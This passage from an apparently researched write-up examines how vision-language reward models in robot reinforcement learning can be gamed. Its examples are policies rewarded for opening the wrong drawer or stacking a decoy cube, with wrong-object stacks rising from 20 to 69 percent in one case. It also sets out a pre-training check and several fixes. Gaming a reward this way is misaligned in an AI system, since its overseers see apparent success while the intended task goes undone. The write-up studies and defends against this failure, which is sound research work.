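The zeros are still optimistic, because the researchers chose the instructions using the same demonstrations. The unfinished clips also came from attempts that later succeeded, so they test whether the VLM judges a task complete too early, but not whether it accepts a trick that no expert would use. One rewritten instruction for closing a box defined success partly as the gripper lifting the box off the table. It worked about as well as the others in training, but a policy might satisfy it without closing the box.

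In Luo and colleagues' check, a team runs the untrained policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, the team should expect training to make these failures more common.

The relevant comparison depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and avoid a similar decoy cube. The untrained policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the right cube. When the decoy was in the position that Robometer scored higher, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training eliminated wrong-object stacks. A reward model that works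 in one scene can therefore fail in another that looks almost the same.

The check correctly predicted the results of nine sets of training runs, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. This is good evidence that the check works for wrong-object failures, but it comes from one team and two tasks. The check also requires someone to think of the failure before labelling it.

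Monitoring during training would have given a warning much later. In the five runs in the earlier table, wrong-object failures had risen only 0.7 points by iteration 10. By iteration 40 they had risen 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. At a similar margin, none of the earlier increases would have been distinguishable from chance.

### Replacing the reward or raising the threshold

Luo and colleagues also built a better reward by training a simple classifier on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, some of them from policies already optimised against learned rewards. Using this classifier alone as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 points for Robometer, and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the two scores gave a gain of 15.5 points, so adding Robometer to the classifier had no measurable benefit.

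Another fix required a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new frames, so pulling out the upper drawer no longer earned credit. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the true reward. A cruder rule that gave no reward if any other object moved made the policy worse, because nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer.

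In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a VLM without fine-tuning was too inaccurate to judge their robot's attempts, so they fine-tuned it on success labels from the first round of real attempts. The fine-tuned VLM accepts an attempt only if its probability of answering "yes" exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false positives but also rejects more real successes. The full method raised the success rate by 39.2 points over the starting policy, but that figure also includes the effects of training on real and simulated attempts.

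A higher threshold helps only if real successes score higher than gamed attempts. In Luo and colleagues' selector runs, a threshold of 0.6 on Robometer's success probability accepted 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of successes. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt once the score passes 0.6. When the researchers tried 0.5 and 0.7 instead, the reward still ranked most wrong-object failures above successes, and 0.7 did slightly worse than 0.5. A team can check whether successes score higher before training by comparing the scores of a few dozen labelled successes and failures.
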